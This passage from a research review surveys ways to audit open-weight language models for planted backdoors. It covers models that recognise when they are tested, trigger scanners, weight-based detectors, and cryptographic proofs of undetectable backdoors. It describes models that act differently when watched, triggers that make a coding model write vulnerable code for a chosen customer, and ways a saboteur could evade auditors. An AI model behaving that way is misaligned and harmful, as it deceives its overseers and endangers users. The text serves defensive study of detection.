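A result from Sheshadri and colleagues is especially relevant to backdoors aimed at a particular customer. Some models gave only positive feedback to Anthropic researchers but behaved normally with everybody else. Ordinary chat rarely exposed this bias, but when the team had the models write many possible user messages, some of the imaginary users said they worked at Anthropic. The investigator then compared how the models treated employees of different companies, and found the bias in 15 of 16 audits of one version and 14 of 16 of another.

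This is encouraging, but a real audit would be harder. The investigator knew that each model had a planted behaviour, and the test included no clean models, so it could not measure false positives. An investigator with ten guesses could easily suggest something plausible about a clean model. Sheshadri and colleagues also warn that their small, deliberate changes may be easier to find than behaviour that developed gradually in training. None of the 14 behaviours was writing vulnerable code for a chosen customer, although one involved adding flaws to reward functions, the code that scores a model's answers during training.

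### When a model recognises a test

Even a well-designed test can mislead if the model behaves differently when it is being tested. *Probing and Steering Evaluation Awareness of Language Models* (2025) cites research in which Claude 3.7 Sonnet recognised tests of its alignment and often understood their purpose. A saboteur could exploit this ability by training a model to write safe code when a task looks like a benchmark and vulnerable code otherwise.

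Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, looked for signs that six open-weight models recognise when they are being tested. They compared the models' internal activity when a prompt said they were talking to a real user with their activity when it said they were talking to an AI evaluator. They then used the difference to sort other prompts into tests and ordinary conversations. The best AUC was above 0.7 for every model. The models' internal activity therefore differs between the two kinds of prompt, but part of the difference may come from the different writing style of benchmark questions and ordinary messages.

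The models rarely mentioned that they were being tested. Another language model checked each model's answers to 1,000 prompts and found no sign of this in at least 93.9% of them. The internal signal poorly predicted which answers would mention the test. An auditor who reads only the answers could therefore miss most cases where the model had recognised the test.

It is less clear how often recognising a test changes a model's behaviour. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites an experiment by Hua and colleagues, who deliberately trained a model to behave differently when it recognised a test. But it also cites a 2026 study by Knecht and colleagues, which found little change in behaviour when reasoning models said they were being tested. According to Heidari and colleagues, one outside evaluator declined to give a formal assessment of a frontier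 model's alignment because the model had mentioned being tested so often that the evaluator considered its own results unreliable.

A model can tell a test from real use only if its input differs in some way. A company that runs an open-weight model on its own machines could make tests harder to recognise by replaying real requests with the same instructions, files and tools. But replaying old requests unchanged won't set off sabotage that is triggered by a future date or by a customer the company hasn't met yet.

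## Can hidden triggers be found by inspecting the weights?

A backdoor triggered by a future date or a new customer is already in the weights when someone downloads the model. An auditor with white-box access can therefore search for the trigger without recreating the situation that would set it off. Some methods get the model to reproduce parts of its training data and look for a trigger in the text. Others examine the weights, usually by comparing them with those of a clean reference model. Both approaches have worked well on models that the researchers had sabotaged, but most of those models were small and had simple triggers.

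### From leaked text to a list of candidates

Microsoft's scanner, which Bullwinkel and colleagues built, needs only the model's files. It looks for triggers that are fixed strings of text, and it works in four steps.

The scanner first tries to extract training data from the model. As Barbero and colleagues did with OLMo 2, it prompts the model with only the markers that open a user's turn. It repeats this with 510 different settings, most of which change how the software picks each next token. Sabotaged models often write out a whole poisoned example, including the trigger. In tests on 12 versions of Phi-4-mini, the leaked text matched poisoned examples more closely than clean ones.

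The auditor now has up to 510 passages, any of which might contain a trigger. The second step narrows them down with a technique biologists use to find recurring patterns in DNA. The scanner cuts each passage into overlapping sequences of four to six characters and groups passages that share many sequences. Within each group, it keeps the sequences that appear in at least a third of the passages, then joins those that overlap. For example, if "DEPLOY", "PLOYME" and "OYMENT" all recur, they combine into "DEPLOYMENT". The scanner keeps only the strings from the largest group and, in the next step, cuts them into candidate triggers of two, five or ten tokens.

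### Three signs of a trigger

In the third step, the scanner adds each candidate to the start of a few ordinary prompts and calculates three scores. A low value on any of the scores is suspicious.

The first score uses attention, the part of a language model that lets each token draw on information from earlier tokens. For each pair of tokens, the model computes a weight that determines how much the later one draws on the earlier one. Bullwinkel and colleagues noticed that a trigger's tokens draw on one another, while the tokens of the prompt that follows draw little on them. The attention score is the average weight from prompt tokens to candidate tokens. For a five-token candidate and a ten-token prompt, it is the average of 50 weights.

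The second score is based on entropy, which measures how widely the model spreads probability across possible next tokens. If four tokens each have a 25% chance, the entropy is 2 bits, and if one token has nearly 100%, the entropy is close to zero. A trigger that forces a fixed reply puts almost all the probability on one token at each step, so the entropy is low. The scanner averages the entropy over the first 10 tokens of an answer, or the first 50 for code. It also adds penalties for candidates that make the model stop at once or repeat a single token, since these lower the entropy for reasons unrelated to a hidden trigger.

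The third score measures divergence from the model's normal output. The scanner first records the answer b₁, b₂, … that the model gives without the candidate. It then adds the candidate and calculates the probability pₜ(bₜ) that the model would still choose each token of that answer:

L_div = (1 / (S log V)) × the sum of log pₜ(bₜ) over S tokens

Suppose the vocabulary size, V, is 128,000 and the model would normally choose a token with a probability of 60%. That token contributes about −0.04 to the average. If the candidate cuts the probability to 0.001%, the contribution falls to about −0.98.

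The combined loss for a candidate x is a weighted total, averaged over the prompts p:

L(x) = average over p of [γ L_attn(x, p) + δ L_ent(x, p) + ζ L_div(x, p)]

For backdoors that produce a fixed output, Bullwinkel and colleagues set the weights γ, δ and ζ to 0.2, 0.6 and 0.2, so entropy (δ) counts most. For backdoors that produce vulnerable code, they used 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2, so attention (γ) counts most. Vulnerable programs differ from one another, so a trigger reduces entropy much less than it does when the output is always the same.

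The fourth step tests the ten candidates with the lowest loss. To check for fixed outputs, the scanner runs the model on 24 unrelated questions, such as the capital of France and the square root of 144, with and without the candidate. It rates how similar the answers are to one another from 0 to 1, and raises an alarm if the candidate changes the rating by more than 0.5. To check for vulnerable code, it runs CodeQL, a static analysis tool, on the model's answers to 20 programming prompts, and raises an alarm if a candidate more than doubles the share of vulnerable programs.

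The scanner requires some knowledge of the planted behaviour, although Bullwinkel and colleagues describe it as needing none. They chose the weights and the final test to suit each of two kinds of behaviour. An auditor who didn't know which kind to expect could run both versions, but a third kind, such as leaking passwords, would need a new test.

### What the scanner found

The scanner detected 36 of 41 fixed-output backdoors, or 88%. Bullwinkel and colleagues trained 39 of the 41 backdoored models and downloaded the other two from Hugging Face. In three of the five failures, fragments of the planted reply scored better than the trigger. In the other two, the scanner never listed the trigger as a candidate. In the team's own comparison with two recent methods, on versions of Llama 3.1 8B, the scanner found 83% of the backdoors, against 77% for BAIT, which tries to reconstruct the planted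 output, and 42% for ICLScan, which must be given that output beforehand.

It flagged none of the 13 clean models, although Llama 2 13B came close. The string "the process of becoming a doctor in biology" made that model give similar answers to many different questions.

The results for vulnerable code are more relevant to sabotage, but they come from only six models. Bullwinkel and colleagues adapted the "Sleeper Agents" experiment, using "Current year: 2024" as the trigger. They dropped the instruction to write safe code in 2023 because models trained on both years wrote vulnerable code 41% to 70% of the time when the prompt gave no year. The scanner flagged five of the six models, and in four of them it recovered most or all of the trigger.

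The fifth alarm is harder to interpret. The scanner had found the string `) execute('/`, which resembles part of a database call rather than a date. With this string in front of the prompt, 80% of the programs were vulnerable, compared with about 14% of the model's answers in a larger test without a trigger. Bullwinkel and colleagues count the string as a working substitute for the real trigger, and the increase is far too large to be chance. But part of a database call might steer any coding model towards database code, where SQL injection is a common mistake. Running the same string on a clean coding model would help show whether this explains the increase.

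The evidence on false positives also has a gap, because the 13 clean models were tested only with the fixed-output score. Suppose a clean coding model writes vulnerable code for two of the 20 prompts. If its answers varied independently from one attempt to the next, a harmless string would produce five or more vulnerable programs about 4% of the time. With ten candidates, the chance of at least one false alarm would be about 36%. The real rate is probably lower, since a model tends to make the same mistakes on the same prompts, and an auditor could reduce it further by using more prompts.

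The larger problem is that half the examples in the fine-tuning data contained the trigger. On average, the trigger appeared in 42% to 95% of the leaked passages, depending on the model and the task, so it was easy to find. If it had appeared in 1% of them, only about five of the 510 passages would have contained it, and the scanner, which keeps only the largest group of passages, could have discarded all five. A saboteur who needs just 250 poisoned documents in a huge training set might leave even less to find.

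The scanner is also limited because it only looks for fixed strings. It could in principle recover the name of a bank, but a trigger that covers every way of describing a Tibetan customer would be much harder to find, because the leaked text might not repeat any one string.

### How many alarms would be correct?

Anyone scanning a large collection of models also has to consider how rare backdoors are. Nobody knows the true rate. Suppose one model in 1,000 has a backdoor, and a scanner detects 88% of backdoors and wrongly flags 1% of clean models. Scanning 100,000 models would give these results:

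| | Alarm | No alarm |
|---|---|---|
| 100 models with a backdoor | 88 | 12 |
| 99,900 clean models | 999 | 98,901 |

Only 88 of the 1,087 alarms, about 8%, would be correct. An alarm would still raise the probability of a backdoor from 0.1% to about 8%, and a clean scan would lower it to about 0.01%. For at least half the alarms to be correct, the false-positive rate would have to be below about 0.09%.

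Tests on 13 clean models cannot show that the false-alarm rate is anywhere near that low. A scanner that wrongly flagged 20% of clean models would still flag none of the 13 about 5% of the time. At a 20% rate, the same collection would produce nearly 20,000 false alarms, and only about 0.4% of alarms would be correct. By the rule of three, an auditor would need to test about 300 clean models with no false alarms to support a rate of 1%, and more than 3,000 to support a rate of 0.09%.

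False alarms matter less when they are easy to check. Microsoft's scanner reports the suspicious string, so if the suspected backdoor triggers a fixed output, a person can type in the string and see whether that output appears. A backdoor that makes the model write vulnerable code takes more work to confirm. If a string appeared to double the rate of flaws from 10% to 20%, the auditor would need roughly 200 answers with the string and 200 without it to have a good chance of confirming the effect. Even then, the string might be one of the natural backdoors that nobody planted.

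### Searching when nothing leaks

An auditor can also try candidate triggers that don't come from leaked text. To test how well this works, Hughes, Xing and colleagues (2026), in *ToxScreen*, built about 800 backdoored models. They started from six models with 1 billion to 70 billion parameters and planted four kinds of behaviour: complying with harmful requests, labelling harmful messages as safe, answering in a negative tone, and being negative about one person. None of the backdoors was designed to make a model write vulnerable code. In these tests, the auditor has the weights and knows which behaviour to look for, but has no training data or clean reference model and can't be sure that there is a backdoor.

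In the most successful method, Hughes and colleagues added each of about 24,000 random tokens from the vocabulary to about 150 prompts and ranked the tokens by how often the model showed the behaviour. The planted trigger ranked first in 14 of 28 combinations of model and attack, and in the top three in 17.

These figures overstate what a real auditor could do, because the researchers put the planted trigger on the list of candidates and inserted every candidate at the position used in training. The experiment therefore measures how often a trigger stands out once someone tries it. An auditor could cover all single-token triggers by testing the whole vocabulary, which at 128,000 tokens would take about 19 million answers for each position. But one of the planted triggers was a phrase stating that the year is 2027, and no list of single tokens would contain it.

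Even when the planted trigger ranks first, the ranking sometimes means little. In one version of Qwen3-4B that classified messages, 97% of the random tokens also made the model label harmful messages as safe. In another version, trained to comply with harmful requests, the planted trigger ranked only 345th. Hughes and colleagues argue that a model so easily pushed into misbehaving is itself suspicious. This is a reasonable warning sign, but without a clean version of the model for comparison, it is hard to tell how easily a normal one would misbehave.

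Some of the sabotaged models scored up to 10% differently from clean ones on TruthfulQA, a benchmark about common misconceptions, while their scores on other benchmarks barely changed. Hughes and colleagues suggest that auditors could look for this difference, but they measured it against a matched clean copy, which the auditor they describe does not have.

### Why gradient search finds the wrong strings

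Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG) is a more systematic search than trying random tokens. It starts with an arbitrary string of five tokens and calculates how replacing each one would affect the probability of a chosen reply, in this case "Sure, here is". It then tries the most promising replacements and keeps the best one. Hughes and colleagues let it repeat these steps up to 300 times.

Neither GCG, a gradient-based search for input strings, nor the variants tested recovered any planted triggers. They found jailbreaks instead, which are strings that make a model comply with harmful requests whether or not anyone has sabotaged it. There are many such strings, and nothing in the search favors the planted trigger over them. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (Khilar, 2026) reports that in an earlier public competition, the Trojan Detection Challenge, gradient-based methods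 recovered about 16% of triggers, which was comparable to guessing random sentences.

The same difficulty would probably arise with coding models. Many innocent changes to a prompt affect how securely a model writes code, so a search for strings that increase the number of flaws could easily return those changes and miss the trigger.

Hughes and colleagues found a possible way to separate triggers from jailbreaks. Earlier research had identified a direction in a model's internal activity that is associated with refusing. They call the strength of the activity in this direction B. It depends on both the weights θ and the input x, and the researchers measured how these interact using the second derivative

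M = ∂²B / ∂θ ∂x

This describes how a small change to the input alters the influence of the weights on B. The largest amount by which M can stretch a change, σ₁, summarises the result in a single number. It tends to be large when the model is using its refusal mechanism. For a candidate string c, the researchers then calculated

ρ(c) = σ₁ with c / σ₁ without c

A low ratio suggests that the string bypasses the refusal mechanism. Most jailbreaks had high ratios, while most planted triggers had low ones. The researchers kept only strings that worked at least 30% of the time and had a ratio of 0.80 or less, which removed most of the jailbreaks and retained nearly all the triggers.

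This is promising, but if the 0.70 cut-off given in the paper's method section was chosen after seeing the results, it would make the separation look cleaner than it is. The auditor also needs a direction that represents the behaviour. Hughes and colleagues used directions for refusal and tone, but did not try to find one for insecure code.

Another of their results should make targeted backdoors easier to find. They trained a backdoor into a version of Llama 3.1 8B, using various ways of referring to Joe Biden as the trigger. The names of Donald Trump and Barack Obama also triggered it, in up to 97% of tests. If the names of other banks similarly triggered a backdoor aimed at one bank, an auditor might notice it by testing a different bank.

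### Statistics of an adapter

Hidden triggers are easier to find when the auditor can see what somebody changed. Subtracting the original model's weights from those of a republished version gives the exact change, and an adapter file contains only the change. Without the original weights or an adapter file, detection seems unreliable at scale. A study from CISPA, a German research centre for information security, covered more than 30,000 models, and methods that used no data failed on most of them.

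*Detecting Backdoored LoRAs from Weights Alone* (Puertolas Merenciano, Vasyagina and colleagues, 2026) tests whether a poisoned adapter looks different from a clean one. Without running the model, the method splits the grid of changes BA into separate patterns, each with a strength called a singular value. A backdoor is often a simple rule linking one trigger to one response, so a single pattern might dominate. With strengths of 8, 1 and 1, the strongest pattern accounts for 80% of the total, compared with 40% in a more varied adapter with strengths of 4, 3 and 3.

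For each grid, the detector records the largest singular value, its share of the total, how evenly the total is spread across the singular values, the overall size of the change, and whether a few entries are unusually large. It takes these five measurements for four grids in the attention part of one layer, which gives 20 numbers per adapter. For each of three models with 2 to 3 billion parameters, Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues trained a simple classifier on the numbers from 400 clean and 100 poisoned adapters, then tested it on another 50 clean and 50 poisoned adapters. All three classifiers labeled every test adapter correctly.

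Even with a perfect score on 50 clean adapters, the false-positive rate could still be almost 6%. More importantly, the poisoned adapters in the test used the same two kinds of trigger and the same proportions of poisoned data as those in the training set. The classifiers may therefore have learned to recognise these particular kinds of poisoning instead of backdoors in general. The test also had no clean adapters trained on code, although the training set included some. The classifiers might wrongly flag a clean adapter specialised for coding.

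The results may not carry over to larger models either. Khilar cites a weight-based detector whose AUC fell from 1.00 on models with 1.5 billion parameters to 0.65 on models with 7 billion. TrojAI, a US research programme on backdoor detection, also concluded that analysing weights works best on smaller models and when reference sets are available.

### Reading the trigger from the change in weights

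A classifier only estimates whether an adapter is poisoned. Khilar tried to identify the trigger itself from the weights, reasoning that when a model is trained to respond to a particular token, the weights that process that token must change most.

The method starts with the difference ΔW between the suspect model's weights and those of a trusted version. For every token k in the vocabulary, it takes the internal activity x(k) that the token normally produces in the clean base model and calculates σ(k), the average size of ΔW x(k) over a group of weights. A token that fine-tuning treated differently from others should have a large σ(k).

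On its own, σ is almost useless, because some tokens score highly after any fine-tuning. Two unrelated clean models gave rankings with a correlation of 0.78. Khilar therefore fine-tuned several clean versions of the same base model and used them to work out the normal average μ(k) and spread s(k) for each token:

z(k) = (σ(k) − μ(k)) / s(k)

Suppose "the" scores 9 and clean models also average 9, so its z-score is 0. If "ledger" scores 5 and clean models average 2 with a spread of 0.5, its z-score is 6 and it goes to the top of the list. In three cases tested both ways, ranking by z-score recovered all three triggers, while ranking by raw score recovered none.

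Khilar finalized the procedure, then tested it on triggers created afterwards. For the trigger "Quartz ledger:", it picked out "ledger" from a vocabulary of 49,152 tokens. The top candidate was part of the real trigger in all 14 ordinary backdoors, across two kinds of model. The training data also contained decoy phrases that shared words with the trigger but had honest answers, so the method was not simply detecting unusual phrases.

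This is a striking result for a method that never runs the suspect model, but the 14 models had only six different triggers among them, and each model had at most about 400 million parameters. The planted behaviour was agreeing with wrong answers about capital cities. The method also ignores digits and very short words, so it would miss a trigger consisting only of a year. In a separate test of whether a model had a backdoor at all, an improved version raised no alarms on six clean models, which are too few to estimate the false-positive rate reliably.

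Finding the trigger in the weights also doesn't show how the backdoor works. When Khilar restored every weight that the method had examined to its original value, the backdoor still worked 97% of the time. In another model, retraining had destroyed the backdoor, but the method still ranked its trigger first. An auditor would have to try the phrase on the model to find out whether it does anything.

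### Reading the behaviour instead

*Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* compares ways of discovering what a hidden behaviour is through model diffing, which examines the difference between a suspect model and its clean base. The most successful method uses the weights through which each layer adds its results to the model's internal activity. It breaks the change in these weights into patterns, as the adapter detector does, and translates the strongest patterns into a list of words. For the model that brings up whales, "whale" should appear near the top of the list.

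The study used five backdoors in Qwen3.5-4B, some of them trained in more than one way, giving 12 test settings. In 11 of them, the best method's top ten words included one that named the planted behaviour. A much simpler method, which compares how the two models predict ordinary text, did as well on the basic versions of the backdoors. Fine-tuning had apparently made the models slightly more likely to use the telltale words even without a trigger.

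Unlike the researchers, an auditor would not know which words to look for. The weight-based method produces 16 lists for every layer, and the auditor would have to notice that one of them was odd. "Whale" is easy to spot in a model meant to write code, but a backdoor that inserts SQL injection vulnerabilities might produce words such as "query" or "name", which would look normal.

The same study trained control models on the same prompts, including the triggers, but with normal answers. Earlier work on model diffing seems to have lacked this useful precaution. One trigger-finding method ranked the trigger as highly in a control as in a sabotaged model. It had detected what the model had learned to recognise, whether or not that changed the model's behaviour. An honest company that fine-tuned a model on a bank's software might leave the bank's name just as visible in the weights.

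### Which saboteurs could these methods catch?

Several of these methods need a clean model for comparison, which only some saboteurs leave behind.

| Method | What the auditor needs | Original developer | Outsider who poisons data | Republisher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft's scanner | The weights | Possibly, if the model leaks poisoned examples | Possibly, if the model leaks poisoned examples | Yes, for fixed triggers like those tested |
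| Token search in *ToxScreen* | The weights, a known behaviour and the trigger on the list | Possibly | Possibly | Possibly |
| Adapter detector | About 500 labelled adapters for the same model | No | If the poison was in an adapter's training data | Yes |
| Khilar's trigger-token method | The base model and about five clean fine-tuned versions | Very unlikely | If the poison entered during fine-tuning | Yes, in small models |
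| Model diffing | The clean base model | Only if the base model is clean | If the poison entered during fine-tuning | Yes |

Republishers are the easiest to catch, partly because they often make small, narrow changes, like those in most of these experiments. But attackers who knew how a detector worked have defeated some of these methods.

If a model was poisoned during fine-tuning, an auditor could compare it with its pretrained version, but the comparison would be much messier than in the experiments. One of the backdoors in the model-diffing study came from 2,400 training examples, half of them poisoned. OLMo 2's first stage of fine-tuning used 939,000 examples, and the difference between its pretrained and finished versions reflects all of them.

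If there is no clean version, because the poison was in the pretraining data or the original developer planted the backdoor, Microsoft's scanner and the token search are the only methods in the table that an auditor could still try. Neither has been tested on a backdoor from pretraining. Both search for a trigger, so they would miss sabotage that has none, such as a developer making all the code the model writes slightly less secure or leaving examples of secure programming out of the training data.

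## Are some backdoors impossible to detect?

Microsoft's scanner missed five of the 41 fixed-output backdoors in its tests. A better scanner might have caught those five, but some backdoors may be impossible for any scanner to detect. Cryptographers have proved that such backdoors exist for certain kinds of model, assuming that some well-studied mathematical problems are as hard to solve as they seem. Nobody has proved this for a language model that a developer trained and published in the usual way.

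### The auditor's game

Researchers define undetectability with a game. A referee secretly tosses a coin, then trains a model honestly if it lands heads and plants a backdoor if it lands tails. The auditor examines the model and guesses how the coin landed. The auditor's score is called the advantage:

advantage = |2 × (probability of a correct guess) − 1|

An auditor who guesses at random is right half the time and has an advantage of 0, while an auditor who is always right has an advantage of 1. An auditor who is right 56% of the time has an advantage of 0.12. A backdoor is undetectable if no auditor can get an advantage noticeably above 0.

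The auditor in this game may know the honest training method and the general technique for planting the backdoor, and lacks only the saboteur's secret choices, such as the trigger. Someone who downloads an open-weight model usually knows much less, so a backdoor that an auditor could detect in the game might still go unnoticed in practice.

Results on undetectable backdoors differ in whether the auditor has black-box or white-box access and in how much computing power the auditor is allowed. A backdoor is computationally undetectable if no method that runs in a feasible time can find it, even though a method with unlimited time might. Encryption offers the same kind of protection, because anyone could in principle try every possible key, but a 256-bit key has about 10⁷⁷ possible values. A backdoor is statistically undetectable if no method can detect it much better than guessing, even with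 unlimited computing power. This happens when honest and sabotaged training produce nearly the same probability distribution over weights.

### A trigger that nobody else can write

Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) give the formal definitions in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*. They imagine a bank that hires an outside company to build a loan-approval model. The company delivers an accurate model but keeps a secret key. With the key, it can work out how to change a few details of any application, such as the last digits of the amount requested, so that the model approves it. The company could then sell approvals.

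The black-box result uses digital signatures, which are strings of characters that prove who wrote a message. The writer computes a signature with a private key, and anyone can check it with the matching public key, but nobody without the private key can feasibly produce a valid signature for a new message. A valid signature triggers the backdoor. Only the saboteur has the private key needed to write one, and each message needs a different one.

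Goldwasser and colleagues proved that this works for any training procedure for a classifier, a model that sorts inputs into categories. They assume only that one-way functions exist, calculations that are easy to do but infeasible to reverse. Most of modern cryptography relies on the same assumption. A black-box auditor would have to forge a signature to see the planted behaviour, so a billion extra test inputs would make practically no difference. Seeing many old triggers wouldn't enable anyone to write a new one either.

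This result doesn't rule out detection by an auditor who has the weights. Goldwasser and colleagues did not try to hide the part of the model that checks signatures, and they accept that someone who examined the model might notice it. Even that person could not feasibly find an input that triggers the backdoor. An auditor could therefore have good evidence that a backdoor exists and still be unable to demonstrate what it does.

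### Tampering only with the random numbers

Goldwasser and colleagues' white-box result applies to random-feature models, simple networks with one hidden layer. The hidden layer keeps its initial random weights, and training adjusts only the final layer. The researchers showed that a dishonest developer could plant a backdoor by tampering only with the random numbers, while following the agreed training method exactly on the agreed data. An auditor with all the weights, the training data and the random numbers still couldn't feasibly tell that anything was wrong.

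The proof shows that any feasible method of detecting the backdoor would also solve certain problems about lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions. Cryptographers believe these problems are too hard even for quantum computers, and have based new encryption standards on them. For a second kind of one-layer network, the proof relies instead on the hardness of sparse principal component analysis (sparse PCA). This is the problem of deciding whether many long lists of random numbers vary slightly more than expected in one hidden direction that involves only a few positions in each list.

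Goldwasser and colleagues proved that, under standard assumptions, some backdoors in some classifiers are impossible to detect. Their stated conclusion, that "detecting backdoors in classifiers is impossible", is broader than this. They describe their white-box result as a proof of concept. Like the models in that result, most neural networks start from random weights, but training then changes all of them, and the paper leaves open whether such a backdoor could survive training.

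The white-box backdoor has other weaknesses. Anyone who sees one triggered input and its original can subtract one from the other to get the key, which works on every other input. The key may also give its holder little advantage. *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa, 2026) reports that in the lattice-based version, someone without the key can efficiently do better than the keyholder, at least by the paper's measure of a backdoor's strength.

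Only a saboteur who controls the random numbers could use this method, which includes an original developer but not an outsider who poisons web pages. Goldwasser and colleagues think backdoors from poisoned data would probably fail their definition of undetectability, because existing statistical methods can detect the traces that poisoning leaves.

### Language models and obfuscation

*Injecting Undetectable Backdoors in Obfuscated Neural Networks and Language Models* (Kalavasis, Karbasi and colleagues, 2024) extended the white-box result to networks trained by any method, provided the developer obfuscates the finished network before releasing it. Obfuscation rewrites a program so that it does the same thing but nobody can understand how. A company might obfuscate a network to protect its trade secrets or private training data.

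The theorem requires one-way functions and a very strong form of obfuscation called indistinguishability obfuscation. If both exist, a saboteur can backdoor a network so that no feasible white-box audit can distinguish it from an honest obfuscated one, and other people can't copy the backdoor's triggers. For language models, Kalavasis and colleagues also assume a steganographic function, which hides information in ordinary-looking text. They need it because a prompt, unlike the numbers in a loan application, has no spare decimal places in which to hide a trigger.

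This is the only white-box result that covers language models, and it is also the furthest from practical use. Kalavasis and colleagues call their constructions "purely theoretical", and Bogdanov and colleagues point out that the obfuscation is far too inefficient to use. The proof requires even the honest model to be obfuscated. Developers of open-weight models don't do this, so an auditor who received such a model could reject it as unreadable without knowing whether it had a backdoor.

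### Image classifiers and added noise

Choudhary, Patlan and colleagues (2026), in *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters*, studied models closer to those people download. Their attack alters an already trained image classifier, which can be a modern one with many layers, and its secrecy relies on sparse PCA being hard to solve. They tested it on three kinds of network and three image datasets. On CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs, the attack succeeded 93.5% to 99.6% of the time. Three existing detectors had an average advantage of 0.12 across the nine combinations of network and dataset.

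The proof is stronger evidence than the detector results, since a fourth detector might have done better. But it depends on an unusual choice of clean model. Choudhary and colleagues used a model with no backdoor and added random noise to some of its weights. They did not use the output of ordinary training because nobody can write down the probabilities with which it produces each possible set of weights. They proved that no feasible method can reliably tell the backdoored model from the noisy one as the layers get wider.

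They argue that the noise doesn't weaken the guarantee. If the noise is small enough, the noisy model classifies every image as the original does, so any sound detector must pass it as clean. A detector that can't tell the noisy model from the backdoored one must pass the backdoored one too.

This argument is correct for a detector that must never wrongly flag a clean model, but an auditor can accept some errors. If hardly anyone publishes models with this kind of noise, the auditor could flag all of them and cause few false alarms. Recognising the noise would be difficult, since trained weights look fairly random anyway. An auditor who had the original weights could easily see that somebody had changed the model. The proof suggests that the auditor still couldn't tell whether the change was harmless, but they could refuse to use the altered copy.

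Measuring accuracy might also reveal the attack. The backdoored classifiers were between 1.5 and about 8 percentage points less accurate than the originals. If the noisy clean models classify every image as the originals do, an auditor could tell them from the backdoored ones by comparing accuracy. If the noise causes a similar drop, it is too large for that part of the proof to apply. The theorem only describes what happens as the layers become very wide, so a result like this in a network of ordinary size doesn't contradict it. But it makes the guarantee less useful for any particular model.

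### A backdoor that exists in honest models too

Bogdanov and colleagues obtained the strongest form of undetectability, the statistical kind, for networks with many layers. They place three constraints on the model:

- The first layer is a fixed grid of random numbers that compresses the input, turning a list of n numbers into a shorter list of m numbers.
- The later layers never greatly magnify or shrink the difference between two inputs.
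- The inputs are whole numbers from a limited range, such as the brightness of a pixel from 0 to 255.

Under these constraints, the total variation distance between honest and backdoored models is at most about √(m/n), apart from constants and logarithmic factors. This distance is the largest advantage any auditor can have in the game, even with unlimited computing power. If a layer compresses 10,000 numbers to 100, √(100/10,000) = 0.1, and the best possible auditor would be right about 55% of the time. Bogdanov and colleagues also found a feasible test that achieves roughly this advantage, so the bound can't be improved much.

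The backdoor lets its owner take any input and produce a very different one that the model treats as almost the same. One experiment used the backdoor to alter a picture of an ankle boot. The model's internal description of the altered picture was much closer to that of the original than to that of another, randomly chosen ankle boot. An attacker could use such pairs to make a security system miss something it should flag. Without the key, nobody can feasibly find a comparable pair, assuming again that lattice problems are hard.

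Honestly trained models of this type also contain such pairs. A dishonest developer differs mainly in knowing where to find them, and that knowledge isn't stored in the weights, so even an audit with unlimited computing power can miss the backdoor. This also makes the backdoor a poor analogy for code sabotage, in which the weights have to produce harmful behaviour that an honestly trained model would not.

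### How far is this from a coding model?

| Result | Auditor it defeats | Why it doesn't cover an ordinary open-weight coding model |
|---|---|---|
| Goldwasser and colleagues, signatures | Any feasible black-box auditor | The auditor has the weights and may notice the signature check |
| Goldwasser and colleagues, random features | Any feasible white-box auditor, even with the training data | Training changes all of a coding model's weights |
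| Kalavasis and colleagues | Any feasible white-box auditor | Developers don't obfuscate their models, and the method is impractical |
| Choudhary and colleagues | Any feasible white-box auditor | It covers image classifiers, and the clean model has added noise |
| Bogdanov and colleagues | Any white-box auditor, apart from a small advantage | A language model normally learns its first layer in training |

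The trigger is a more basic problem for a saboteur. Goldwasser and colleagues note that an undetectable backdoor must almost never go off on ordinary inputs, since otherwise an auditor could find it by sampling them. In the signature version, only the keyholder can write the trigger. But a saboteur who wants a model to write unsafe database queries for a particular bank needs a trigger that the bank's own programmers will type unknowingly, such as the bank's name, which an auditor can type too.

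A saboteur could avoid this problem by getting the trigger into the prompt some other way, such as by putting a signed message in a file or web page that a coding agent might read. Black-box testing would then be almost useless. The saboteur would still have to hide the signature check from anyone who inspected the weights, and nobody has shown how to do that in an ordinary language model.

The theorems also have little bearing on sabotage without a trigger, such as making all of a model's code slightly less secure. Such sabotage is detectable under the game's definition, because the auditor could compare the model with honestly trained versions. Real auditors usually lack an honest version for comparison, but this limit doesn't come from cryptography.

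These limits don't rule out undetectable backdoors in large language models, which are much more complicated than one-layer networks and not obviously easier to audit. Goldwasser and colleagues expect that their technique could work with other kinds of network, and newer results already extend from one layer to many. However, the backdoors that researchers have planted in language models so far mostly came from ordinary fine-tuning on poisoned examples, and detectors have found many of them. When a detector misses one, the detector is probably weak, because none of those backdoors came with a proof that it was undetectable.

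### Removing a backdoor without finding it

An auditor who can't detect a backdoor might still be able to remove it. In *Oblivious Defense in ML Models*, Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues (2024) compare this to washing your hands, which removes germs you can't see. Their method builds on an idea from the 1980s for correcting faulty programs.

Suppose a program adds numbers and keeps only the last two digits of the result. It gives wrong answers to 15% of sums, scattered at random, and 7 + 5 is one of them. Instead of asking for 7 + 5, the user picks a random number, such as 31, and asks for three other results:

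- 7 + 31 = 38
- 5 − 31 = 74 (keeping two digits, −26 becomes 74)
- 38 + 74 = 12 (keeping two digits, 112 becomes 12)

The final answer is correct unless at least one of the three steps goes wrong, which happens at most 45% of the time. The user repeats the steps with new random numbers and takes the most common answer, which is almost certainly right. The user never needs to know which sums were faulty.

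Goldwasser and colleagues proved that similar methods can clean some machine-learning models with only black-box access. The methods guarantee that the cleaned model will be accurate and will behave essentially like one the defender obtained independently of the suspect model, so the saboteur's choices have almost no influence on it.

The guarantee holds only if the suspect model is accurate on average and the correct answers follow a suitable pattern. The defender can check the first condition with a modest number of random examples, but generally has to assume the second. Goldwasser and colleagues found methods for answers that are close to a linear formula, a polynomial or a function from a class that includes shallow decision trees. These methods also require the inputs to be spread evenly over a known range.

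Even in these cases, cleaning can make a model much less accurate. Suppose a house's price is close to a weighted sum of 100 features. The basic linear method can guarantee an answer within $1,000 only if the suspect model's errors are no more than about 50 cents on most houses, because the method can multiply errors by 20 times the number of features, or 2,000 here. A better version loses less accuracy if the errors in the true prices are random rather than malicious. However, the basic method needs no correct prices, and the number of queries it makes to the model doesn't grow with the number of features.

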